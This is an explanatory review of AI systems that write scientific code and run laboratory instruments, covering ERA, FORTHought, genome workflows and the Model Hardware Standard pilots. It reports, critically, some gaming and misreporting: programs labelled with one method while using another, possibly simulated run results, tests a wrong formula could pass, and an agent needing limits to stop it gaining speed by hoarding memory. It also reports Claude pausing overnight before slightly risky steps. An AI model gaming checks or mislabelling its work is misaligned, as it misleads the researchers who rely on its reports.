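
A syntax check and a trial run can show that a function runs, but not that its formula is right, and the paper gives little detail about the domain check. The prompt instructs the model to supply a test example with each function, so if the model gets a formula wrong, it can also write a test that the wrong formula passes.

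It is also unclear how often the code ran. Lu and colleagues describe a sandbox with time limits, but one of their prompts tells the model to "simulate" running the functions and write down the results. The published record of the gas problem gives a molar volume of 13.738 litres. The function would return 137.2 litres for those inputs, and the final answer of 169 g/mol requires the larger number. The smaller number could be a typing error, or the model may have written it without running the function.

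Even a correct formula can give wrong answers when its assumptions don't hold. The molar-volume function assumes an ideal gas, which is reasonable at 20 kPa. For carbon dioxide at 25 °C and 100 atmospheres, it would return about 0.25 litres without any warning. Carbon dioxide is a liquid under those conditions, and a mole of it takes up less than a quarter of that volume.

Comparing the final answer with a reference is a stronger test, provided the reference is right. In the paper's other worked example, a current of 8.46 A deposits silver on a tray for 8.0 hours. Faraday's law gives

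8.46 A × 28,800 s ÷ 96,485 C/mol × 107.87 g/mol = 272 g.

The reference answer of 33.98 g is roughly what one hour would deposit. TTE also calculated the charge for only one hour, and the paper counts TTE's answer of 31.6 g as correct. A version that searched with the whole question answered 285.6 g, which the paper counts as wrong even though it is within 5% of the true value. A function that correctly converts hours to seconds could therefore fail this test.

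This problem extends beyond TTE. Most benchmarks for model-written code check whether the code passes artificial unit tests rather than whether its results are chemically accurate, according to *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a collection of hackathon projects. One of the projects, ChemCodeBench, instead compares the energies that a model's code calculates with values from a public database.

### Software written to improve a score

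Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) also has a language model write scientific software, but it judges each program by a score calculated from data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which starts when a researcher provides a task, some data and a measure of quality. The model writes a program, and ERA runs it and calculates its score. The model then rewrites the program to try to improve the score, often with a summary of a published method in its prompt.

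Always rewriting the best program could get the search stuck, so ERA keeps every version and picks the one with the highest priority:

priority = *r* + *c* · (1/*n*) · √*N* / (1 + *V*)

Here *r* reflects the program's rank by score, *n* is the number of programs so far, *V* is the number of times the search has visited this program or its descendants, and *N* is the sum of *V* over all programs. The constant *c*, which the team set to 1, controls how much the search explores. Suppose *r* runs from 0 to 1, *n* is 100 and *N* is 400. The best program, visited 39 times, has a priority of 1 + 0.005 = 1.005. A program with an *r* of 0.95 and one visit has a priority of 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, so the search tries this program next.

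One task was to combine single-cell genetic data from different laboratories, removing technical differences while keeping biological ones. ERA searched for programs using one dataset, and the team tested them on six others with 1.7 million cells in total. Of 87 programs, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best one scored 14% higher than the top published method, partly because it combined two existing methods, ComBat and BBKNN. Adding ComBat's correction also improved the published version of BBKNN.

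ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions. In a test on the 2024–25 season, its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the US government's combined forecast (lower is better). This test used data from May 2025, which included any corrections made after forecasters would have had to submit their predictions. Real forecasts are more convincing because nobody knows the outcomes when they are submitted, so the programs cannot have fitted the answers. The team began submitting weekly flu forecasts in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy for all three viruses. According to Google Research (2026), the academic who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards is also a consultant on the project.

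The score measures only what the designers included in it. ERA's genetic programs were developed on samples of 20,000 cells, and some failed on the full datasets. One version of BBKNN produced only 30 of the 78 required measurements, and the team notes that the search had not selected against programs that ran out of memory or time. Experts who read 33 of the programs found two that did not use the method they were instructed to use. One was supposed to implement LIGER but used ComBat instead. A good score would not reveal this, and a laboratory that trusted the program's label would report the wrong method.

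### Will models still need conventional software?

In *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), Corin Wagen argues against the view that much conventional scientific software will become obsolete because models will write their own simulations or reason from first principles. He says people rarely state this view outright. Wagen works on simulation tools for chemistry and materials science, and acknowledges that this biases him.

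There is good evidence for the view he opposes. Kamber (2026), in *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, tested Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4.7, against two standard chemistry programs. NMR spectroscopy produces peaks whose positions depend on the surroundings of each hydrogen or carbon atom. For 20 compounds, Claude predicted the hydrogen peaks with an average error of 0.079 parts per million, the lowest of any tool tested. For carbon, its error was 1.37, compared with 1.48 for MestReNova. Neither program can work out a structure from its spectra, but Claude did so for eight simpler structures in every attempt. For seven harder structures, it also received the starting material of the reaction. Without that information, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026), the model could keep repeating its reasoning and never settle on an answer.

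Models can also write simulations that run much faster than general packages. *Born for the Task* (Han, Yang et al., 2026) presents MakoBORN, in which agents write a quantum-chemistry program for one molecule and one computer. One large calculation took 1.41 hours, against an estimated 109 hours for a general package. That is 77 times faster, or 9.8 times when development time is included. In *Talking to your simulator*, Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026) at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, report building wildfire simulators from scratch in a day. They are also developing a way for models to operate existing simulators.

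Wagen's first argument for conventional tools is that they contain expertise. To simulate a drug molecule bound to a protein, an agent has to add missing hydrogen atoms, choose equations for the forces between atoms, and decide how long the system should settle before measurements begin. Wagen accepts that current models can often work this out, but doing so takes time and tokens, which becomes a problem when the simulation is one step of many. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) support part of this argument in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, where they point out that written descriptions of simulations always leave some choices open. But an agent could work out a procedure once and save it, as TTE does. The lasting advantage of an established tool is therefore that people have tested its choices, though these may not suit a new problem.

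Wagen also argues that specialist tools take less computing power. Even if Claude can predict NMR peaks, he would rather use a small prediction model that runs quickly and can be retrained every week on a company's new data. He adds that the two programs in Kamber's test are far from the best available. His argument for using programs instead of reasoning in text is strong for routine predictions, but a program written by a model could take just as little computing power to run.

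His next reason is that calls to familiar tools leave a useful record. Some drug companies run every molecule their chemists design through the same simulations. If an agent uses them too, its results are easy to compare with the chemists', and a scientist can see from the log what it was investigating. A log can also store programs that a model wrote, but someone has to read them. Chow and Li (2026) worry in *Can AI Agents Reliably Optimize Computational Chemistry Codes?* that models now write long programs faster than researchers can review them in detail.

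Wagen's strongest reason is that a simulation can reveal a model's mistakes. A model may predict that a molecule fits into a pocket in a protein, and a docking program, which tests how the two shapes fit together, can show that the molecule is too big. Wagen notes that docking is poor at predicting how tightly a molecule binds, so the check is useful only for some questions. The check also has to be independent of the model, and it would not be if the model had written the docking program.

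Successful simulations written by models have relied on independent checks of this kind. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had Claude write a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude worked for a few days and compared its results with those of CLASS, an established program for the same job. For a while, Claude tested its program with only one set of cosmological values, which left many errors undetected. The results eventually agreed within 1%, though not under all conditions, and Mishra-Sharma does not consider the program ready for production use.

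Han and colleagues estimated MakoBORN's errors on the large molecule by comparing its results on small molecules with calculations that did not use the shortcuts, then extrapolating. Chow and Li had one agent speed up established chemistry packages while a second agent checked each change on different test cases and accepted or rejected it. People still had to anticipate side effects, for example by setting memory limits so the first agent could not gain speed by storing too much.

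So even if models write most new simulations, laboratories will probably still need trusted software to test them against, unless they can use measurements instead, as with hospital admissions for ERA. Testing is hardest when neither is available, such as when simulating a material that nobody has made, in conditions that no existing program covers. A model-written simulation can then run without errors and give a precise answer that nobody can yet check.

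## FORTHought: fixed analysis procedures instead of code written afresh

Many laboratory analyses follow a procedure that a researcher has already settled on and repeats for every sample. A language model that writes a new program for each request may choose a different method each time. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) describes FORTHought, a platform that therefore gives the model typed tools instead of letting it write analysis code. Each tool contains one researcher's procedure for one instrument. Most of the team works at FORTH, a research centre in Crete, and eleven researchers used the platform over about six months.

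Their main example is photoluminescence, the light that a material emits after another light source excites it. A researcher records the spectrum at about twenty levels of excitation power, finds the emission peak in each one, and fits a power law:

peak intensity = *a* · (power)ᵇ

If the exponent *b* is 1, doubling the power doubles the intensity. The value of *b* helps physicists work out what process produces the light.

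### A deterministic tool behind a schema

When a model writes the analysis code, the result of run *i* is

*R*ᵢ = *f*(*D*, *P*, τ, *s*ᵢ)

where *D* is the data, *P* is the prompt, τ is the temperature and *s*ᵢ is the random seed, which changes from run to run and can change the method. Adamidis and colleagues call their alternative typed mediation, and it splits the work into two steps:

*x* = *m*(*D*, *P*, *S*)

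*R* = *T*(*D*, *x*)

The model *m* reads the request and the schema *S*, then chooses a tool and its inputs *x*. The tool *T* does the analysis. Chance can affect only the choice of *x*, so two runs with the same *x* give the same result.

That condition is easy to overlook. Another FORTHought tool measures the spacing of the patterns that lasers leave on a surface, using images from an electron microscope. The model reads the magnification printed on the image and sends a call with these inputs:

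```json
{"file_id": "<UUID>", "mag_label": "x40000"}
```

The schema rejects a call that uses `magnification` instead of `mag_label`. But the label is ordinary text, so if the model misread x40000 as x4000, the call could still pass, and the spacings would come out about ten times too large.

The model also reads a "skill", a short document that lists the tools, the researcher's preferences and what to do when something fails. Without instructions for failures, a model that gets an error message may find another way to produce a plausible but wrong result. Adamidis and colleagues warn that a badly written skill is worse than none, because it pushes the model towards the wrong tools.

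### Thirty questions about one routine

The photoluminescence procedure belonged to a fourth-year doctoral student, who had refined it over several years without documenting the details. The team built a first version of the tool from their own assumptions, then asked her thirty questions over two sessions. Seven of her answers contradicted what they had built. The table lists six of the differences. (*R*² measures how closely a fit follows the data, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

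| Decision | First version of the tool | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the peak | Lorentzian curve | Voigt curve, a blend of Lorentzian and Gaussian |
| Part of the spectrum to fit | the same at every power | wider at high power, narrower at low power |
| Acceptable fit | *R*² of at least 0.95 | *R*² of about 0.90, judged by eye |
| Peak intensity | area under the fitted curve | height of the peak |
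| Power law | one fit | two fits, split near 10 µW |
| Outliers | removed | kept |

After the corrections, the tool's exponent agreed with her manual result to within 0.02, and the analysis took minutes instead of about two weeks. The team estimates that a new tool needs at most three half-hour interviews and about an hour of programming. Most of the effort goes into running the tool on real data and correcting it until the researcher agrees with the output. For the microscope tool, the whole process took about a day.

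An interview captures what a researcher does, which may not be the best method. Another laboratory might have good reasons to remove outliers or to measure the area of a peak instead of its height. The tool copies the student's routine, which keeps new results comparable with her old ones but also preserves any weakness in the routine.

### Why the tool runs in the laboratory

The student's measurements are in a proprietary file format that only one commercial program can open. The licence ties that program to a single workstation, and the institution forbids uploading raw data to outside services. The microscope tool depends on the calibration of one microscope. Both tools therefore have to run on local machines, but the model can run anywhere that can call them through the Model Context Protocol.

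Adamidis and colleagues describe local placement as a structural requirement. The raw files do require it, but the student's software can export the data as an ordinary table, and the team used such a table in their own test. An agent that writes code could also run on the laboratory's workstation, so the licence and file format alone are not reasons to prefer typed tools. Local placement also does not fully protect unpublished findings, because a model in the cloud receives whatever the tool returns, and a fitted peak can reveal a finding without the raw spectrum.

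### One dataset, four platforms

To test reproducibility, the team gave the same exported photoluminescence data to FORTHought and three commercial assistants, four times each. The prompt asked for fits at every power level, the peak's intensity and position, and a power-law fit.

| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
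| Exponent *b* | 1.025 every time | 0.899 to 1.000 | 1.001 to 1.025 | about 0.24 |
| Spread in peak intensity | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | – |
| Average time per run | 34 s | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 changed its method between runs. It found one emission peak in the first run and two in the others, and it modelled the background in several ways. Claude always found one peak, but usually the wrong one, and it never fitted the same part of the spectrum twice. Gemini missed a unit conversion that the exported file needed, so it fitted the wrong region every time. FORTHought's results matched across runs, except that rounding changed the fifth decimal place of one coefficient in one run.

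The exponents alone would not have revealed most of these problems. All of Claude's values are within the fit's uncertainty (±0.027) of 1.025, although Claude mostly analysed the wrong peak. Gemini's values were also close to one another, but all were wrong. Only GPT-5.5's lowest value, 0.899, is clearly different. With that exponent, doubling the power multiplies the intensity by 1.86, compared with 2.04 for an exponent of 1.025.

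Values other than 1.025 are also defensible. The team got 1.036 when they fitted the data with a Lorentzian curve and a different window.

Four runs are also too few to show how reliably the model chooses the same inputs. A model that chose differently in one run out of five would still make the same choice in all four runs 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Adamidis and colleagues cite further evidence from *ChatSpatial*, a similar system for analysing gene activity across a tissue, in which three models selected the same tools every time, even at the highest temperature. But selecting the same tool is easier than also selecting the same settings.

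### How much of the variation comes from the short prompt

The comparison was uneven because FORTHought's tool contained the student's answers to thirty questions, while the commercial assistants had to choose the peak shape, window and background themselves. Adamidis and colleagues did this deliberately, since scientists often leave such choices to assistants. Their test is good evidence that a short request produces varying methods, but it doesn't show whether an assistant given the student's written procedure would vary much.

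Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They ran each model ten times with every combination of two prompt styles and four temperature settings, making 480 attempts in total. The models had to merge the files, identify reappointments, calculate yearly rates for each department and fit a regression. The results varied even at temperature zero, and they formed distinct clusters.

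The differences mostly arose while the models were preparing the data. The instructions did not say how to order tied records or what to do with missing department names, and each choice changed which records were included in the regression. Most attempts still found no significant relationship, as did a human analyst, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. The models wrote their code in a single attempt and could not inspect or correct it, so agents that check their work might do better.

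Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured how much a single choice can change the result of an analysis. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for one fund and asked how six properties of the market had changed. On trading volume, agents that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points, but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice. Telling the agents in the prompt to count shares would presumably have removed nearly all the disagreement.

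One instruction would not have been enough for every question. Among some agents that used the same type of measure, estimates of market efficiency varied about as much as they did across all agents, because those agents differed on other choices.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) provides the most direct test of a written procedure. One of its three datasets concerned whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, a question that 29 human teams had already analysed with differing results. When AI agents received one human team's documented method, with permission to depart from it, their estimates clustered around that team's result. So a written procedure can probably remove much of the variation that Adamidis and colleagues observed, at least when it covers the choices that affect the result. The interviews that Adamidis and colleagues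 held were a way of finding those choices.

A model that can only call a fixed procedure through a typed tool cannot search for a method that gives the answer its user wants, unless the schema exposes enough settings to allow it. A written procedure lacks this safeguard. Bertran and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the hypothesis, in about 5,000 runs. Agents told to look for support declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told to be sceptical, depending on the dataset. Screening out invalid analyses with a second model reduced this effect but did not remove it.

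### Saved programs and repeated mistakes

A laboratory can also get identical reruns by saving a program a model has written and running it again, as some agents that operate instruments do with their own scripts. If a researcher checks the saved program and someone adds a strict schema, it becomes a typed tool. FORTHought therefore differs from ordinary generated code mainly because the student made corrections and the model cannot change the method later.

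Saved programs need checking because a mistake in one is repeated each time it runs. Gao and Xiao built a second system in which one agent writes a fixed script and another reviews it before anyone sees the results. Across ten projects, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the analysis and about 40 other major errors. In one script, a procedure labelled as a randomisation test was not a valid one but would have produced believable numbers.

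Checking a procedure only when it is new may not be enough. A tool that assumes a single emission peak will fit one peak to a sample that has two. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) inserted faults, such as outdated inputs and numerical errors, into two scientific workflows. Fixed rules without extra validation let through 37 invalid results across 60 test cases, while validating every result let through none. Adding a language model to choose corrections and review results made no measurable difference. The faults were artificial, so these counts don't measure how often real workflows fail.

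Agreement among agents is a poor substitute for such checks. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change with the same kind of trend regression, which the wording of the instructions may have encouraged. In an earlier study, 58% of the human teams had used a different approach. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of results. After seeing the five top-rated reports, 87% of the agents counting dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars. The agents that switched seem to have copied whichever report they noticed, with no analytical reason.

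When researchers use only one fixed procedure, they also can't see how much the answer depends on that choice. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times and reporting all the results. Gao and Xiao's second system does this more efficiently. Agents list the defensible methods for a published study, a separate agent rejects the invalid ones, and the fixed script runs a selection of the rest. The system ran 1,755 analyses across ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 per study. For two of the ten, none of the valid analyses supported the published conclusion at the usual level of significance.

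FORTHought could offer something similar by including several accepted procedures in one tool. One procedure is probably enough for routine measurements, since the aim is to compare samples. When a paper depends on the result, it would be useful to know that a Lorentzian fit gives 1.036.

### Whether stronger models are more consistent

Adamidis and colleagues argue that a more powerful model would not solve the problem, because greater capability does not make a model deterministic. In support, they cite *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents at Argonne National Laboratory. The agents' hardest task on an X-ray instrument was to compare two images of a sample and choose the coordinates of a bright, isolated particle. Adamidis and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini scored 0% on this task, Claude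 3.5 Sonnet 25% and OpenAI's o3 100%.

These results do not support the argument well. The large differences are between models, and o3 was both the most accurate and the most consistent on the X-ray tasks, so a better model did help. A typed tool would not have made the task much easier, because the model would still have to choose the coordinates as inputs. Vriza and colleagues found that human feedback helped the agents call functions correctly but did little to improve how they read images.

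The results were less clear on a second instrument, a robot that makes thin films. There, o3 often invented commands in the simplest task, which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could complete. Each model had only four trials on the X-ray tasks, and all of these models are now old.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer stronger evidence for the claim. They ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Their measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of

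(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the model succeeded. A task that a model always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Consistency stayed low even in recent models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The tasks involved general assistance and customer service, and the measure records only success or failure, so a model could score 1 while using a different method each time.

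Determinism is separate from capability, and the software that runs a model can make its output deterministic, as the fix from Thinking Machines does. But the output is only sure to repeat if the request is identical. In the example that opens Adamidis and colleagues' paper, a researcher adds some missing labels to a prompt, runs it again and gets a different peak position. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction still changes how well many models perform. With a typed tool, new wording cannot change the method as long as the model makes the same call.

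### From a research question to a workflow

The same division of labour can apply to workflows, which are analyses that run as dozens of linked programs on a computing cluster. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general rule for workflows that lets the model discuss the request freely with the user but allows nothing to run until it passes a check against a machine-readable specification.

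Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*, restrict the model further, to filling in a form. Their system analyses data from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human DNA sequences. If a scientist asks to compare European and African populations in the HLA region, which is important for immunity, the model enters the population codes EUR and AFR and the region's coordinates on chromosome 6. The team calls the completed form a structured intent. An ordinary program then turns it into a workflow, and the same intent always specifies the same analysis. (The program also uses the measured size of the data and the number of available processors, so the number of parallel jobs can differ between clusters.)

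Domain experts write the tables that the model uses to translate ordinary terms into codes. The team tested the experts' documents, which include these tables, on 150 requests, counting an answer as correct only if every field was right. With the documents, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 44% to 83% and GPT-5.4 from 39% to 80%. Most of the gain came from the tables of population codes and gene coordinates. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 71% with those tables alone but 62% with all the documents, so extra guidance can also reduce accuracy.

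The documents also contain practical advice, such as downloading only the part of a chromosome that the analysis needs. For six regions, this reduced the data transferred from 21.6 GB to 1.69 GB. Three complete runs on a cluster finished without a failed task, and the model accounted for less than 15 seconds of each run.

Claude filled in every form correctly when a request used exact codes or common names. It scored 87% when it had to infer genes from a phrase such as "breast cancer susceptibility", 73% when the request left out necessary details, and 57% when the request contained invalid terms. The program that builds the workflow cannot detect these errors, so if the model enters the wrong gene, the cluster will run the analysis correctly and reproducibly on that gene instead of the intended one.

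For this reason, a scientist has to approve the plan before the system downloads any data, and again before the workflow runs. Approval is useful only if the plan shows the model's choices in a form the scientist can check. For example, someone who asked about sickle-cell disease needs to see that the model chose HBB, the gene responsible for the disease, and which populations it will compare.

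## Model Hardware Standard: agents that operate laboratory instruments

FORTHought and the genome workflows analyse recorded data. If the model picks the wrong gene, a scientist can rerun the analysis on the right one and lose only computing time. A model that operates instruments uses up samples and moves equipment, and its mistakes can change the result of the next measurement. Coscientist operated instruments in 2023 with code for particular machines, but each new kind of instrument needed its own connection.

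On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices. It began as a collaboration with Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, and Forlini (2026) describes it as Anthropic's first move into "physical AI". MHS works with any language model and with any device that has a programming interface. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview, but had not published the text two days after the launch, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the announcement and the first users' accounts by the technology company noze.

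### A driver, its tags and a reference file

Most laboratory instruments have their own programming interface, so making two of them work together usually takes a custom program. Janelia researcher Arco Bast says this can take weeks for a complicated experiment (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*). Linking each pair of devices separately requires up to 21 links for seven devices, while a common interface requires only seven connections.

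MHS provides this interface through a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver accepts a small set of commands, mainly "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). It also announces the device on the network in a standard format so agents and other devices can find it.

A model needs more information about a device than its commands. For example, the weight of a robot arm affects how to move it safely, but it may appear only in a paper manual. Users therefore add tags to the driver in ordinary language, by writing them or answering an agent's questions, much as the doctoral student did for FORTHought. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

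Suppose a heater can reach 100 °C but the laboratory's plastic plates soften above 80 °C. If a tag sets the limit at 80 °C, the driver should reject a command to heat a plate to 95 °C, even if the model doesn't account for the plastic. A limit in the prompt would work only if the model applied it. But the driver can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote down, so someone who knows the equipment should check the generated file. Limits on single devices also don't rule out every dangerous combination. For example, a robot arm and a plate reader can both be within their limits when the arm pushes a plate against the reader's closed door.

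An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol, type them at a command line, or put them in a code file that runs many in sequence. With the first two, the model can read each result before it chooses the next action, while a code file can run without the model.

Laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments, such as SiLA 2, which dates from 2018, and factories use one called OPC UA. According to noze, MHS adds a description of the device that a language model can read, including the device's physical constraints.

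### Scripts for work that is too fast for a model

A language model may take several seconds to read a measurement and write its next command, but many instruments need a response much sooner. A feedback loop that corrects a laser every microsecond makes five million corrections in the five seconds a model might take to respond. Calling a model at every step of a long routine is also expensive.

Anthropic describes how Claude dealt with this when it aligned a laser. Claude adjusted the laser, used a camera to see how far the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had learned how its adjustments affected the beam. It then wrote a deterministic script that performs the whole alignment as a single command, with no further reasoning by the model.

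A much simpler script of this kind might look like this:

```python
def align(mirror, camera, target, tolerance=2, max_steps=50):
    for _ in range(max_steps):
        error = target - camera.read("spot_x")    # pixels
        if abs(error) <= tolerance:
            return True
        tilt = mirror.read("tilt_x")
        mirror.write("tilt_x", tilt + 0.5 * error / 8)
    return False
```

The number 8 is how many pixels the spot moves per unit of tilt, which the model found by experiment. The script corrects half the remaining error at each step to avoid overshooting. A spot that starts 40 pixels away moves to 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 pixels from the target, so the script finishes after five moves.

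Suppose someone remounts the camera upside down. The same tilt now moves the spot the other way in the image, so the error grows from 40 pixels to 60, 90 and 135. The script doesn't check for this, and once the beam leaves the camera's view, the reading may be only stray light. A limit on the mirror's tilt in the driver would stop the movement, and the last line makes the script report failure if it runs out of steps. An agent watching each step might notice that the error was growing, but one more line of code would also detect it.

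Agent-written control scripts therefore need the same checking as saved analysis programs. But the physical setup can also change after the test, so a script that passed in June may be wrong in July even if its code hasn't changed.

### Relocking a laser at QuEra

The most detailed pilot comes from QuEra, which builds quantum computers whose basic units are single atoms. Lasers control the atoms, and each laser has to stay at an extremely precise frequency. A feedback system "locks" the laser to that frequency, but a strong vibration or a blocked beam can break the lock, and the computer then stops until someone restores the lock.

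Restoring it is difficult because the lock signal can be misleading. Filters inside the laser favour certain wavelengths, called modes, and after a disturbance the laser can settle into a neighbouring mode. It is then stable and looks locked, but it is at the wrong wavelength. Fine adjustments can't move it back. The operator has to sweep a coarser control until the laser jumps to the right mode, and then compare the wavelength with an absolute reference.

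QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company gave this problem to Claude on a dedicated test system with about $0.7 million of hardware. Claude proposed a recovery method, tried it through MHS, read the results and refined it, often overnight. Engineers set the scope, reviewed each step and decided what counted as proof. The resulting program runs without a model. It reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and chooses a recovery. It reports success only if the lock signal is good and the absolute wavelength is correct.

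The table compares the program with earlier methods.

| Method | Success rate | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Script written by QuEra's specialists | 58% | about 150 seconds |
| Claude's script during development | 96% | about 6 seconds |
| Claude's final script | 99.3% (695 of 700) | 0.9 to 14 seconds |

The last row is the best supported. QuEra reports 695 recoveries in 700 trials, with 100 trials for each of seven types of fault. The 58% and 96% figures come from noze, and neither of QuEra's own articles on the project includes them. The two sources also differ on how long the earlier script took to develop. noze says several months, while QuEra (2026), in its press release, says two to three weeks for a team of four. It is unclear whether the earlier script was tested on the same 700 trials, so the improvement from 58% to 99.3% is only a rough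 comparison.

In all five failures, the program correctly reported that it had not recovered the lock. QuEra attributes the failures to one condition of the test equipment, not to the program's logic. If all five involved the same type of fault, the success rate for that type would be 95%. The laser also changed modes by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered every time. These recoveries are reassuring because nobody had designed the faults, but 43 successes in 43 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

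QuEra then had Claude adjust the feedback system's 12 settings to make the lock steadier. By noze's account, the measured error, which Claude was trying to reduce, fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. In an unattended test of about 19 hours, the laser never lost its lock. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, QuEra would have expected about 30.

A later test compared Claude with a human expert more fairly. A specialist tuned the same laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings, and the team compared the two sets of settings on an instrument that Claude had not used. The results were indistinguishable across most of the frequency range, but the specialist's settings left one strong source of noise near 220 kHz, where operators don't normally look, and Claude's reduced it about a thousandfold. This is a smaller gain than the tenfold figure suggests, but the independent test is much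 better evidence that the gain is real.

The laser suited this approach unusually well because Claude could reverse a bad setting within seconds. That let it make about 12,500 evaluations and undo every change that broke the lock. Few experiments in biology or chemistry allow mistakes to be undone so quickly. Even with the laser, QuEra found that Claude could not diagnose hardware faults, and an engineer more than once stopped it from pursuing results that looked right but were not. noze reports that Claude also paused for permission before steps it judged even slightly risky, which left some experiments waiting all night. QuEra's team preferred this to too little caution.

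### Carnegie Mellon and Janelia

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS to measure dose-response curves, which show how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The work needs a liquid handler to prepare a series of dilutions, a plate reader to measure them, and a robot arm to carry plates between the two. The equipment ran on three computers with incompatible software. noze reports that the drivers and the program coordinating them took about eight hours to write, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation. According to Anthropic, the experiments then ran about three times faster than before.

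In one experiment, the agent started with a top concentration of 200 µg/mL. The signal saturated, and the fitted curve had an *R*² below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, repeated the experiment at half the top concentration and accepted the second result without asking anyone. This was reasonable, since saturated readings carry little information about the dose. But an agent allowed to repeat an experiment until the fit looks good could also discard a true result that fits badly. The record should include every discarded plate and the reason for discarding it.

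The team also tested the system with six faults, each introduced before a run started: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. noze reports that the system blocked the run in all six cases before any device moved. With so few tests, a system that blocked only 61% of such faults would still pass all six about once in 20 attempts (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Software could also detect all of these faults before the run started, and none developed partway through.

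At Janelia, MHS helped mainly by making it easier to connect devices. Virginie Ruetten's microscope rig used seven programs from different vendors, which she had to start in a fixed order. MHS replaced them with one shared record of every device's state, held in the computer's memory, which any program can read. noze reports that adding a camera used to take several days and now takes minutes. Buntz reports that Bast has also used MHS to steer a microscope through a sample of neurons. These reports cover setup time and convenience, but not whether the experiments produced better results.

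All the pilot reports are early and come from organisations that worked with Anthropic before the launch, so they are more likely to describe successes than an independent survey. They also don't separate the effect of the standard from that of the model. People wrote QuEra's earlier script without Claude, and Claude wrote the later one with MHS. Anthropic notes that many developers already connect Claude to single devices without the standard. A better test would have the same model operate the same instruments, first through custom connections and then through MHS, and compare the setup time and number of errors.

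### When the cause is a bubble

At the drug company Genentech, Claude used MHS to automate a common test for the amount of protein in a sample. This included finding how fast the liquid handler should draw up and release each liquid. Claude chose about 140 µL per second for water and 10 µL per second for a protein solution, and Genentech's experts considered both values reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

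Then the protein solution foamed. Bubbles change the volume that a pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and spoil the final optical reading. Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs and retried in the same well with different settings. Each retry stirred the liquid and made more foam. Genentech's researchers had to explain that the cause was physical. Claude then moved to a clean well and mixed less, and kept doing both for the rest of the run. noze reports that the lesson became part of a reusable procedure for handling liquids.

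An agent that operates laboratory instruments should know which commands it can safely repeat, and a driver's tags would be a sensible place to record this. Retrying is often the right response to a software error. For example, repeating a database request that timed out usually does no harm, because the first request left the data unchanged. In an experiment, however, the first attempt has already changed the sample, so repeating it can make the problem worse. If the sample is scarce, there may not be enough left to start again.

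The error message also reported only the symptom, an unexpected liquid level, which could come from foam, an empty well, a bent tip or a faulty sensor. Each needs a different response. A chemist at the bench would see the foam immediately, but Claude received only what the instruments sent, as Coscientist did when an air bubble spoiled its caffeine measurement. Better reasoning helps only if the readings contain enough information to tell the possible causes apart.

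Another pilot, at Tetsuwan Scientific, a company that automates biology laboratories, suggests a remedy. A camera was pointed at a tube held by a robot. When the camera detected bubbles in the liquid, the system searched for other connected devices, found a centrifuge and sent staff a message proposing to spin the tube gently. It probably mattered both that the camera made the cause visible and that the system asked before acting, though this is a single incident. A laboratory can't monitor everything with cameras, but it can point them wherever bubbles, spills or misplaced plates are common.

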